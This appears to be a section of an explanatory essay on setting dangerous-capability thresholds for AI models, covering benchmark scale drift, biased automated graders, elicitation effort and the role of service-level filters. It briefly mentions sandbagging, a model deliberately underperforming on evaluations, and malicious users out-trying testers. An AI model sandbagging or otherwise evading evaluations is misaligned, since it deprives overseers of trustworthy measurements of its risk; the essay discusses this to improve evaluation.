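### Thresholds when the questions change

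The FUSE test shows why a threshold on a calibrated scale can't simply stay at the same number. Jin and colleagues use IRT to turn each model's answers into a score for hazardous knowledge. They fix every question's discrimination at 1, because twelve models are far too few to estimate 3,773 separate values. They also assume that a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time. They then shift the scale so that the twelve models average 0, so each score depends on which models were tested. On the chemistry questions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.21 with 79.5% correct, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored −4.09 with 44%.

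Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 1 on this scale, which GPT-5.5 exceeds. If stronger models replaced the older ones in a later version of the test and the average rose by 0.5, GPT-5.5's score would drop to 0.71, below the threshold, even though its chemistry knowledge had not changed.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that scores from different versions of the question bank are not directly comparable. They plan to link the versions through shared questions, but they have tested this only on synthetic data because they haven't yet replaced the chemistry and biology questions. A regulator would therefore have to define the threshold by fixed questions or tasks instead of a number, and convert it to each new scale. The fixed questions would have to remain secret, and some would have to be hard enough to measure future models.

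FUSE also measures defense, which is how well a model resists increasingly persistent requests for harmful help, and the severity of what it produces when it complies. GPT-4o-mini grades both. It ranked conversations and answers in broadly the same order as three human experts did, but its scores on a 100-point scale were 23.8 points higher for defense and 18.4 points higher for severity. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. Reliable rankings can show which of two models is more resistant, but a threshold requires accurate scores. If a regulator required a defense score of at least 80, a model could pass with 90 from GPT-4o-mini although experts would probably have given it about 66.

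### Prompts, users and safeguards

The same model can fall on either side of a threshold depending on how hard the evaluator tries. In a 2024 review of its own policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk low that it had seriously underestimated its models. Tools and set-up can matter as much, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Shah and colleagues warn that a malicious user may put in much more effort than the developer's testers, and suggest giving testers extra advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

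A measured ability is therefore best treated as a minimum. OpenAI also lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, among the dangers it is studying. If a model can do this, a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe, even if the evaluators calibrated the test carefully.

Ability is also only one part of risk, and Raman and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy. In the FUSE results, for example, the correlations between knowledge, defense and severity across the twelve models were only 0.33 to 0.56, and defense scores ranged from 60 to almost 100. Jin and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the severity of a model's harmful answers by how often it gives them. If two models both produce answers with a severity of 60, but one complies with 5% of harmful requests and the other with 50%, their expected harm is 3 and 30, even though a test of knowledge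 alone could give them the same score.

Some of that protection may come from the service rather than the model. In the FUSE defense test, one system returned empty replies in 78.6% of conversation turns, and Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a valid refusal. Someone who stole the model's parameters could run it without any filter that sits outside the model.

The level of ability that counts as dangerous also depends on who uses the model. Anthropic has separate thresholds for helping people with a basic technical education and for helping well-funded teams, because a model that only explains known methods may help the first group a great deal and be almost useless to the second. The dangerous level can depend on defenders too. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. If that works, a system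 with the same cyber ability could do less damage a year later.
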